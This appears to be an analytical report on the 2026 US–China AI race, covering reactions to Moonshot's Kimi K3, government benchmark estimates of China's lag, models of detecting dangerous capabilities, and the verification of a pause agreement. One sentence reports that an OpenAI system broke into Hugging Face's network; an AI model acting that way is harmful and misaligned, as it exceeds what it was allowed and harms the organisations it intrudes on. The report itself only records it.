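Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed 2,000 American adults in June 2018 and showed some of them arguments about an AI arms race with China. Respondents tended to agree both that the United States should invest in military AI to avoid falling behind and that it should cooperate with China to avoid a race. Politicians in Washington who favor either policy could therefore claim public support. In spring 2025, Gallup asked about 3,100 Americans to choose between safety and speed. Eighty percent preferred to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if development slowed down, and 9 percent wanted AI developed as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer rules.

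Gallup's question did not mention China, so the results don't show how many people would change their answer if they thought China was about to take the lead. A researcher could easily test this by telling half the respondents that a Chinese model had caught up, telling the others nothing, and asking everyone Gallup's question. With about 1,100 people in each group, the survey would have a four-in-five chance of detecting a fall from 80 percent to 75.

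But officials set export controls, and they may react differently from voters. War games such as Intelligence Rising, in which players act as governments and AI companies, come closer to the situation officials face. Its organisers, reviewing 43 games over four years, describe races that destabilised the game and agreements between players that were hard to keep. They did not randomly vary what players believed about their rivals, so the games suggest how a false claim might do harm but don't measure how much.

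### Kimi K3

On 16 July 2026 the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 and said that anyone would be able to download it by 27 July. With 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training, it would be the largest downloadable model. Moonshot's blog post was fairly restrained. According to Gizmodo's *China Just Dropped Another Bomb on America's Frontier AI Companies* (2026), the company acknowledged that K3 trailed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol overall. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, also ranked it third, behind those two. K3 came first on a narrower leaderboard, for coding the parts of websites and apps that users see, according to ANI's *Moonshot AI Launches Kimi K3 Model, Rivals US AI* (2026).

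Constantin (2026) collected reactions in *Trump's AI advisor says Kimi K3 shows...* a day after the Chinese model Kimi K3 was announced. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, blamed American regulation and wrote, "This is how you lose the AI race." The investor Vinod Khosla blamed immigration policy. Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of the AI industry, questioned the trillion dollars that American companies were spending and wanted a congressional investigation. Sacks and Marcus had been making much the same arguments for years, and both could point to a strong Chinese model as an illustration.

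Within a week the White House offered another explanation. AFP's *White House accuses China's Moonshot of stealing Anthropic AI* (2026) reports that a senior official accused Moonshot of covertly copying Anthropic's most advanced model. Stan's *White House: Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026) reports that the official also said Moonshot had used banned Nvidia chips. Nvidia's chief executive at the time, Jensen Huang, disagreed.

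The two explanations call for different policies. If regulation was holding American companies back, the government should loosen it. If Moonshot had copied an American model by distillation, the government should protect American models better, and K3 would show that Chinese companies can follow quickly but not that they can lead. The State Department took the second view of Chinese AI companies generally. According to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, which cites Reuters, a cable told American diplomats around the world to raise the issue of distillation and named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. The analysis argues that Washington had turned an ordinary technique into a diplomatic grievance.

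Some of the pressure on the government was commercial. Many companies preferred Chinese models to more powerful but more expensive American ones, according to CNA's *Trump under pressure from all sides over Chinese AI surge* (2026). *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans* (Feng, 2026) reported that by the end of July people in Silicon Valley were debating whether the United States should ban Chinese models. *Panic over Moonshot’s Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for ‘open’ AI* (2026), a commentary, argued that a ban would put American researchers at a disadvantage because the rest of the world could keep using the models. It also pointed out that Hugging Face had used a Chinese model to defend itself when an OpenAI system broke into its network that month.

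By mid-September K3 had fallen from third place to ninth, behind newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI, according to the Associated Press. Any company looks stronger just after a release than a few months later. Officials pay most attention at release, so they tend to see the gap when it is narrowest.

### The argument against slowing down

That September, after Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for slower AI development, the main objection in Washington was that the United States would fall behind China. On 13 September Trump said the country was leading China in AI and he wanted to keep it that way, because whoever wins the race "wins". House Speaker Mike Johnson said losing the lead would be a "national security threat". *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026) reports both remarks. Two days later Johnson ruled out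 a moratorium for the same reason, as Qi reports, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said laboratories should answer for what they create but the country had to stay ahead.

Amodei accepted much of this. He wanted democratic countries to slow down only as much as they could without losing their lead, and told CBS News that his "toughest dilemma" was what to do if China carried on. Alvin Wang Graylin, a technology executive who has worked in the United States and China, calls the belief that China would carry on and win "complete BS" in CFR's *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*.

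Even if Graylin is wrong, the size of the lead matters. Suppose American companies slow to half speed while Chinese companies continue at full speed. The American lead then shrinks by half a month every month, so a six-month lead lasts a year and a six-week lead lasts three months. People who disagree about whether the lead is weeks or months will therefore disagree about whether there is time for a slowdown, even if they agree about the danger of AI.

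The calculation assumes that Chinese progress does not depend on American progress. But anyone who believes Moonshot built K3 by copying Anthropic's model should expect Chinese companies to slow down, at least somewhat, when there are fewer new American models to copy. The White House's complaint about K3 therefore weakens its argument against an American slowdown.

The argument that restricting American companies helps China was already familiar from other fields. When Mark Zuckerberg testified to Congress in 2018, a photographer captured his notes. The notes, quoted by the AI Now Institute, included a reply in case a senator suggested breaking up Facebook, which was that this "strengthens Chinese companies". An article in Lawfare accepts that American superiority in AI can bring benefits, but argues that AI's costs and benefits should still be weighed like those of other technologies.

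Chinese commentators thought the two American camps had more in common than they admitted. Li Yong, of the China Association of International Trade, told Qi that both treated AI as the key to American dominance, and that the companies were using safety warnings as a face-saving excuse for huge investments that had not yet given them an overwhelming edge. Zhou Mi, a trade researcher, said Americans always assume that other countries will treat them as they would treat others. In Chen's article, Xin Qiang of Fudan University worried that the effort to contain China was pushing safety aside. The Foreign Ministry objected to "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition". Thorbecke (2026) writes in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* that Beijing saw the calls to slow down as an attempt to hold China back.

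Both articles appeared in the Global Times, which had reasons to present China as a close rival. To support the claim of American anxiety, Qi cited Stanford's AI Index, which put the gap between the two countries' best models at only 2.7 percent. Readers in Beijing may find that figure flattering, but an American politician can also use it to argue that slowing down is too risky.

Chinese officials were worried about American AI too. On the Sunday Trump spoke, the state security minister, Chen Yixin, published an article warning that hostile forces could use AI against China's political system. According to the Associated Press, he named Claude and GPT as examples of models that make it easier to find and exploit security flaws. Anthropic and OpenAI had themselves publicised this ability, partly to explain their caution.

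### An accord and a hotline

On 29 September Trump gathered technology executives at the White House, where OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for AI. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes a one-page pact that Trump called "morally binding". It calls for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards, and refers vaguely to future laws. Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility", and Amodei called the accord "a start".

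A run of safety failures had led to the accord, so the administration could respond to evidence of danger as well as to news about China. But the accord sets no penalties and no limit on speed. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models what such an agreement would change. In the model, three laboratories each decide how much of their computing power to put into making AI more capable. The first to succeed has the best chance of a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any of them ruins all three.

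| In Gan's main example | Time taken | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratories race | 18 months | 75% |
| One rule on speed binds all three | 69 months | 4.1% |

The period runs from AI that can automate programming to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75 percent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and does not offer them as estimates. If every laboratory had to spend 25 percent of its computing power on safety instead of 5 percent but kept racing, the risk would fall only to 53.6 percent. In this model, audits like those in the accord can therefore reduce the danger, but they don't slow the race, because each laboratory still gains as much as before by speeding up.

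Gan attributes most of that incentive to the prize for coming first. This follows partly from the model's design, since Gan chose the strength of the contest so that the laboratories would race at the assumed speed. The model also treats the prize as fixed, but laboratories and governments act on how large they think the prize is. A president who says that whoever wins the race "wins" is making a claim about the prize, and people who believe him have more reason to hurry.

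A few days before the accord, during Xi's visit to Washington, the two governments had agreed to hold regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which match almost word for word except that the American one calls the technology "SI". Berkowitz reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that the talks would take place by November. The governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to the Associated Press's *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

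A channel for incidents could stop one government from mistaking the other's accident for an attack. It would not correct a mistaken estimate of the other side's AI unless the talks also covered what each country is building. Still, the alarm over K3 did not prevent the agreement, which came only two months after the White House accused Moonshot of theft.

### Is China racing towards AGI?

Americans who argue for racing to AGI often assume that China wants it as much as the leading American companies do. In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. Critics pointed out that its report gave very little evidence that China had such a programme.

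Some evidence suggests that China is pursuing AGI. Liang has described it as DeepSeek's goal. In February 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, told investors that AGI was the company's main objective, and days later Alibaba promised to spend at least 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, on AI and cloud infrastructure over three years. Some researchers feel caught in a race. In September 2026 Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher who expects AI to overtake him at his own speciality, wrote that slacking off would be pointless because other companies would carry on, and that he had no choice but to join "the cruel arms race". *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) also quotes him as saying that he especially did not want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI.

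The other reading is that China mainly wants to put AI to use, and its published plans support this. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which had called for a Manhattan Project, has since taken an interest in how China uses AI. Its *Two Loops* (2026) argues that open Chinese models make it cheap to use AI in factories, logistics and robots, which strengthens China's lead in industry.

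Spending seems to support the second reading. Alibaba's promise comes to about $18 billion a year, roughly a fifth of what Alphabet planned to spend in 2025. But Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes the Chinese approach to constraints on the industry as well as to policy, and a company that can't buy enough advanced chips will look uninterested in the largest models even if it wants to build them. Alibaba and DeepSeek also don't speak for the Communist Party, which could leave AGI to private companies for now and take over later.

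Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, has warned against a new version of the "bomber-missile gap" error. The comparison fits in at least one respect, because the forecast of 500 Soviet bombers rested on a guess about what Moscow wanted. According to the Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, many people in Washington now believe that whoever reaches AGI first will gain a decisive advantage. People who believe this will find it natural to assume that Beijing believes it too and is acting on it.

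The comparison is weaker for what China has already built. Nobody in Washington could inspect a Soviet missile, whereas anyone with enough computing power can run K3, so the uncertainty is mainly about unreleased models and intentions. American analysts also made the opposite mistake in the 1960s, when they assumed that the Soviets would settle for a small missile force. An official who concludes from China's current plans that Beijing will never try for AGI could be repeating that mistake. China is short of advanced chips, so if it diverted them from the factories and services its plans emphasise to one or two laboratories, that would be better evidence of a change in its intentions than anything in the next Five-Year Plan.

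## Checking what a rival's AI can do

On 18 July 2026, two days after Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) reported that the model had "all but erased" the American lead in AI, citing its first place in a test of front-end coding. Five days later, British and American government testers reported that K3 was far behind the best American models at hacking. Both results could be right. Anyone who had taken the headline as a general estimate could correct it within a week, while correcting the belief in a missile gap took four years and a new kind of satellite.

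The testers could work this fast because Moonshot had released the model. A model that a rival keeps private is much harder to check, and so is a promise to stop building new models.

### Testing released models

The American testers work at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In September 2025 CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the best American model won on almost every benchmark, and its lead was largest in software engineering and hacking. That December CAISI found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking was only modestly better than DeepSeek's best model, though it beat all the American models in the comparison on one set of competition math problems.

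In May 2026 CAISI (2026) estimated that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier. To get a figure in months, CAISI treats models as students and benchmark tasks as exam questions. A model of ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability

1/(1 + exp(−(θ − δ))).

CAISI uses all the results together to estimate each model's ability and each task's difficulty, and compares each model with earlier ones. On its scale, a model that leads another by 400 points has ten times the odds of solving a given task. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93 percent of the tasks that V4 Pro has an even chance of solving. V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which was eight months older.

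V4 Pro matched American models that were only two months old, according to DeepSeek's own results. Some of CAISI's scores, in percent, show how both estimates were possible.

| Test | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (SMT 2025) | 99 | 94 | 96 |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA) | 96 | 91 | 90 |
| Fixing reported software bugs (SWE-Bench Verified) | 81 | 79 | 74 |
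| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2, semi-private set) | 79 | 63 | 46 |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench, private) | 78 | 60 | 44 |

DeepSeek's V4 Pro was 3 points behind GPT-5.5 in mathematics and 34 points behind on PortBench. Leading models now solve almost all the problems on the mathematics test, so it can no longer separate them. China Daily's report in October of a 3 percent gap and CAISI's estimate of an eight-month gap may therefore both be accurate for the tests they used. CAISI's estimate deserves more weight because CAISI committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results and included tasks that DeepSeek was unlikely to have trained on, while DeepSeek chose which benchmarks to report.

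Z.ai said that its GLM-5.2, released in June, fell between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 at coding. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) gave it 42 percent on PortBench, compared with 61 percent for Opus 4.8. The assessment put its overall ability level with GPT-5.2, which was six months older, but found it only about four months behind at hacking. Using its own tasks, Britain's AI Security Institute put GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind at hacking, depending on the test. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that the gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. By late November, Ahmed (2026) was reporting in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind because of export controls, problems with Chinese chips and an American crackdown on distillation.

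The choice of American models for comparison also affects the size of the gap. ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn known flaws in the Chrome browser into working attacks. Shen (2026) reports in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that K3 scored 32.2 percent, while leading American models, which the testers did not name, averaged 76.2. Two weeks earlier, CAISI had measured GPT-5.5 at 41 percent and Opus 4.8 at 38 on the same benchmark. K3 was therefore fairly close to American models from earlier in the year and far behind the newest. The two sets of scores are not perfectly comparable, since GLM-5.2 got 21 percent in one report and 24 in the other.

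### Can a government grade its competitors fairly?

When CAISI published its first DeepSeek evaluation, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind." Hartford's *The Demonization of DeepSeek* called the evaluation a political "hit piece" meant to protect American companies from open models. NIST describes CAISI as part of its effort to secure American leadership in AI, so suspicion of the evaluation is reasonable.

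But CAISI has also published results that don't suit that purpose. In 2025 it found that DeepSeek's best model cost more to use than a comparable American one, but in 2026 it found that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was cheaper than its closest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks. It said GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable downloadable model when it came out. It also used Z.ai's recommended prompt for the mathematics tests, which raised the scores by 5 to 10 percent.

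Some of CAISI's testing choices suit one purpose better than another. It tested the American models with some of their safeguards switched off so that they would not refuse dangerous tasks. This is right for estimating what each country's AI can do, but customers get the models with the safeguards on. CAISI also gave equal weight to hacking, software engineering, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. If it had given hacking less weight and mathematics more, V4 Pro would have looked closer to the frontier.

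PortBench is the hardest part to check because CAISI keeps the tasks secret. If it published them, developers could train on them. The best available check comes from the British testers, who used different tasks and also found GLM-5.2 about level with Claude Opus 4.6 at hacking. Britain is an American ally, so a Chinese official might not find this convincing. Chinese researchers could repeat the public tests themselves on the public versions of the American models, but not with the safeguards off.

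Political control could affect which test results an agency publishes. A letter about CAISI from Senator Budd's office (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the White House had reined in the testing unit. If an agency published only the evaluations in which American models did well, readers would get the wrong impression even from accurate numbers.

### Why a test shows only the least a model can do

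An AI that completes a task can do it, but one that fails may lack the ability or may have been given a poor prompt, too little time or too few attempts. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) presents a model of this problem.

They place dangerous capabilities on a single scale. An AI system's true level is *y*, and the testers' estimate is the highest level at which any test succeeds. The tests' sensitivity at level *u* is *r*(*u*), which is high where there are many good tests and zero where there are none. The probability that the estimate is no higher than *v* is

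exp(−∫ from *v* to *y* of *r*(*u*) d*u*).

Suppose the sensitivity is 2 at every level and a system is one level above a danger threshold. The testers have a 1 − e^(−2), or 86 percent, chance of noticing that it has crossed the threshold, and their estimate is on average half a level too low. If the sensitivity is only 0.5, the chance falls to 39 percent, and the average estimate can be up to two levels too low. If capability rises by two levels a year, this drop in sensitivity increases the average delay in noticing that a system has crossed the threshold from three months to a year.

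When nobody has built tests for higher levels of capability, the estimate of what a system can do stops rising even as the system improves. The mathematics benchmarks have nearly reached this point.

The UK–US assessment of K3, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), included a simulated attack on a company's network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, but completed the whole attack on one of its ten attempts. Testers who ran it only once would probably have concluded that it couldn't finish. On ExploitBench, K3 never ran code of its choice on the target in 41 tasks. If we treat the tasks as equally hard, that result is still consistent with a true success rate of up to 7 percent.

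Bova and colleagues assume that a system always fails tests above its true level. A model that has trained on the test questions can pass such tests, so its result is a lower bound on its true level only if the tasks are new to it. Ordinary evaluations may also fail to detect differences in how Chinese models behave and how secure they are, according to the House Homeland Security Committee (2026).

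An analyst should therefore assume that a rival's model can do somewhat more than it has shown, but it is hard to decide how much more. Z.ai's prompt raised mathematics scores by 5 to 10 percent, and AISI thinks its setup underestimated downloadable models only slightly. Measured corrections like these are safer than a large margin based on fear. In the 1960s, such a margin produced projections of thousands of Soviet interceptors, against an actual 64.

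### Estimating unreleased models

Two sets of laws require developers to disclose information about their most powerful models. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, with the strictest duties for those whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million. These large developers must publish a safety framework and, when they release a new model, summaries of their risk assessments and of any outside evaluators' role. They must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. The law prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks, with fines of up to $1 million. The fines discourage false reassurance about these risks, but a developer can still exaggerate how good its model is at mathematics.

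The European Union's AI Act requires a company to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a general-purpose model has passed, or will pass, 10²⁵ operations in training. Such models count as posing systemic risk unless the company shows otherwise, and their developers must test them and report serious incidents. The Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, so it is unclear how far it covers models used only inside a company.

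Companies give regulators much of this information in confidence, so a competitor or a foreign government learns only what the regulators or the company publish. A Chinese laboratory that does no business in California or Europe does not have to tell regulators there anything.

Outside evaluators can supply some of the missing information if a developer gives them access. CAISI tested Anthropic's restricted Claude Mythos Preview and published a PortBench score of 80 percent, compared with 61 percent for Opus 4.8. A rival could use these scores to tell roughly how far ahead the restricted model was without learning how Anthropic built it. But evaluators see only the version the developer gives them, and the developer may have a newer one.

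When outsiders cannot use a model, analysts have to work from chips, electricity and money. Suppose satellite pictures and utility records show that a company has a 100-megawatt data centre. If each chip needs 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling, the building holds about 70,000 chips. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, together they could do about 2 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days, twice the Californian threshold. This gives a rough upper limit on how large a model the company could have trained there in that time, whereas a test gives a lower limit on what a model can do. Analysts can also see a data centre under construction a year or more before anyone can test the models trained there.

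Computing power is a poor guide to capability, however. A company's chips may be serving customers, and it may rent others elsewhere. Methods also improve. Dario Amodei estimates that the cost of reaching a given capability falls about fourfold a year. At that rate, an analyst who misjudges a rival's chips by a factor of two could misjudge its AI by six months, which is about as large as most recent estimates of China's lag. Distillation makes the error worse because it reduces the computing power a company needs.

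Budgets require even more guesswork, since they combine spending on chips with spending on land, salaries and servers for customers. They are easier to find when a company is publicly traded. Z.ai went public in Hong Kong in January 2026, so outsiders can now follow its revenue, which was $105 million in 2025.

### Missiles, models and chips

Cold War inspectors could count physical objects such as missiles, but only part of AI can be counted this way.

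| | Missile launchers | Trained models | AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | Possible from satellites and on-site visits | Hardly possible | Possible inside declared data centres |
| Copying | Requires building another | Takes hours | Requires an advanced factory |
| Civilian use | Little | Extensive | Extensive |
| Speed of change | Years | Weeks or months | A new generation every year or two |

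Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. Stored at one byte each, they take up 2.8 terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Inspectors could watch a company delete its copy without knowing whether another existed. But running a large model at full speed takes many advanced chips, which only a few factories make. Inspectors checking compliance with an AI agreement would therefore probably have to count chips.

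Inspectors would need records of what the chips were doing as well as a count of them, because the same chips can be used to answer customers' questions by day and train a new model at night. A missile silo is much easier to interpret because it has no plausible civilian purpose.

Checking quickly also matters, because a test result describes only one version of one model, whereas a satellite picture of a missile field remained useful for months. Since the July assessment, Moonshot has introduced K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* calls the company's most capable downloadable model. The assessment doesn't cover that model's hacking ability.

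### How long an agreement can hold

Suppose two countries agree to pause anyway and let inspectors in. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, asks how much time each would have to detect cheating and respond. Under Plan A, a proposal from the AI Futures Project, the United States and China would pause from 2035 to 2040, with inspectors counting chips and auditing data centres.

In Gan's main example, the follower is six months behind the leader. It advances through its own research and by picking up the leader's ideas, which closes 10.6 percent of the gap each month. This help fades as the gap narrows. If the follower's own research adds *a* a month, the gap is *G* and the share closed through borrowed ideas is *δ*, it catches a leader that has stopped after

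(1/*δ*) ln(1 + *δG*/*a*) months.

Under Gan's full calculation, which also accounts for the follower's research speeding up over time, a six-month lead gives the leader 12 months.

During the pause, both countries stop improving their models but keep adding computing power, which doubles every six months. The later the follower starts to cheat, the more chips it has and the faster it catches up. If it starts after one year, it needs 8.6 months to catch up. If it starts after two years, it needs 5.7 months, although the gap between the two countries' models has not changed.

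Gan then asks when cheating pays. Each country gets 2.5 if both keep the pause and 1 if both race. A country that cheats without an answer gets 3.2, and one that keeps pausing while the other cheats gets 0.6. Inspectors discover cheating at an average rate of *m* times a month, and discovery is useful only within a window of *w* months. They therefore catch a cheat in time with probability 1 − e^(−*mw*), and the other country then restarts, which leaves both racing. Cheating doesn't pay if

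*m* ≥ ln((3.2 − 1)/(2.5 − 1))/*w* = 0.383/*w*.

Inspection at rate *m* lowers each country's payoff by 27*m*. Neither country will accept a loss greater than the 1.5 it gains from pausing instead of racing, so *m* can't be higher than about 0.056. Inspection within that limit can deter cheating only while the follower's catch-up time, *w*, is at least 6.9 months. *w* falls to that level after 18.9 months, and from then on the inspection needed to deter cheating would take away more than the countries gain from the pause.

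| Change to the main example | Last month in which the pause can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Inspection costs half as much | 31.8, the last month the model covers |
| Inspection costs twice as much | The pause cannot start |
| Answering a discovery takes two months | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Follower has as much computing power as the leader, and borrows no ideas | The pause cannot start |

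The dates depend on payoffs that Gan made up for illustration. They are also generous, because the model requires only enough inspection to make cheating unprofitable. At the start of the pause, that means just a 32 percent chance of catching a cheat in time. If a government insisted on 90 percent, the pause could not begin, because it would require about 0.19 discoveries a month, more than three times what either country would pay for.

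The result also depends on assuming that inspectors never raise a false alarm and that a follower gains a decisive advantage if it overtakes the paused leader. In Gan's own simulation, however, the leader still reaches the most advanced AI first. The payoffs reflect much less danger than the scenario used in the rest of the paper, in which a race ends in catastrophe 80 percent of the time. With those risks, a country that discovered cheating would at first rather keep pausing than race, so its threat to restart would not deter cheating. Safety research makes the threat credible after about six months, but the agreement can then hold only until month 10.4.

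The shrinking window depends on much less, only that the models stop improving while computing power keeps growing. If the agreement also froze each side's stock of chips, the follower's catch-up time would stay at 12 months. Gan takes the growth of computing power as given and does not examine such a freeze. A freeze would be expensive, because the same chips also serve paying customers, but inspectors can count chips more easily than anything else in AI.

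### Two objections to disclosure

Revealing what an AI system can do might speed up a close race. In the race models, rivals take more risks under some conditions when they know each other's capabilities. For example, a leader that believed it was a year ahead might skip a month of testing if it learned its lead was only three weeks.

Under secrecy, though, the leader won't necessarily keep estimating its lead at a year. It may guess that the lead is three weeks, or that it has already fallen behind, and the Cold War record gives little reason to expect such guesses to be accurate. The objection is strongest when a developer is hiding a strong system that nobody suspects. In that case, a confidential report to a regulator would make more sense than publication.

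The other objection is that disclosure leaks methods. Sometimes the result alone helps competitors, as when OpenAI's o1 showed them that reasoning models worked. In Gan's example, where the follower gets 81 percent of its initial progress from the leader's ideas, halving how fast those ideas spread lengthens the follower's catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9. The leader can then pause about three months longer without falling behind, and the risk of catastrophe falls from 29 to 18 percent. So a developer may have a safety reason, as well as a commercial one, to guard its methods. Gan also cites Coe and Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can threaten a country's security.

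### What to disclose and what to keep

A rival needs to know roughly how capable a system is, what harm it could do and how well its developer controls it, but not the methods the developer used to build and control it.

| | Disclose | Keep back |
|---|---|---|
| Level | Scores on tests chosen in advance, with the number of attempts | Full answers and reasoning, which rivals could train on |
| Risks | Which dangerous tasks the system can complete, and serious incidents | Working exploits and other harmful instructions |
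| Safeguards | How often attacks get past them, and who tested this | The attacks that work |
| Identity of the model | A digital fingerprint of the file | The weights, training data and methods |

The joint assessment of K3 already follows much of this pattern. It gives the steps K3 completed and the number of attempts, but not the attacks K3 wrote. The fingerprint is a short code calculated from the model file. Any change to the file changes the code, so inspectors could use it later to confirm that a company was running the model they had tested.

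A government could in principle test a company's model on secret tasks without showing the company the tasks or taking a copy of the model. It could do this with software that lets people run approved calculations on data they cannot see. OpenMined, a non-profit, develops such software, and NIST lists a research agreement between OpenMined and CAISI.

A developer could also give a range instead of an exact score, which reveals less about how close the race is. For example, it could say that its best internal system is no more than six months ahead of its best public one. But if it later has to change that answer to "more than six months", it announces an advance, even though the advance may be small.

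Reports also have to arrive in time. In Gan's main example, a one-month delay in responding to a discovery ends the pause about four months sooner. A report that arrives a month late has the same effect, so California's quarterly schedule would be too slow for checking such an agreement, though it may be adequate for a regulator tracking a company's risks. Monthly figures for computing use, with immediate notice when a model passes an agreed level, would suit a pause better.

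A developer could still show inspectors its second-best system, though chip records make that harder. If the model it presents accounts for only a quarter of the computing power it used for training that year, inspectors can ask what the rest produced.
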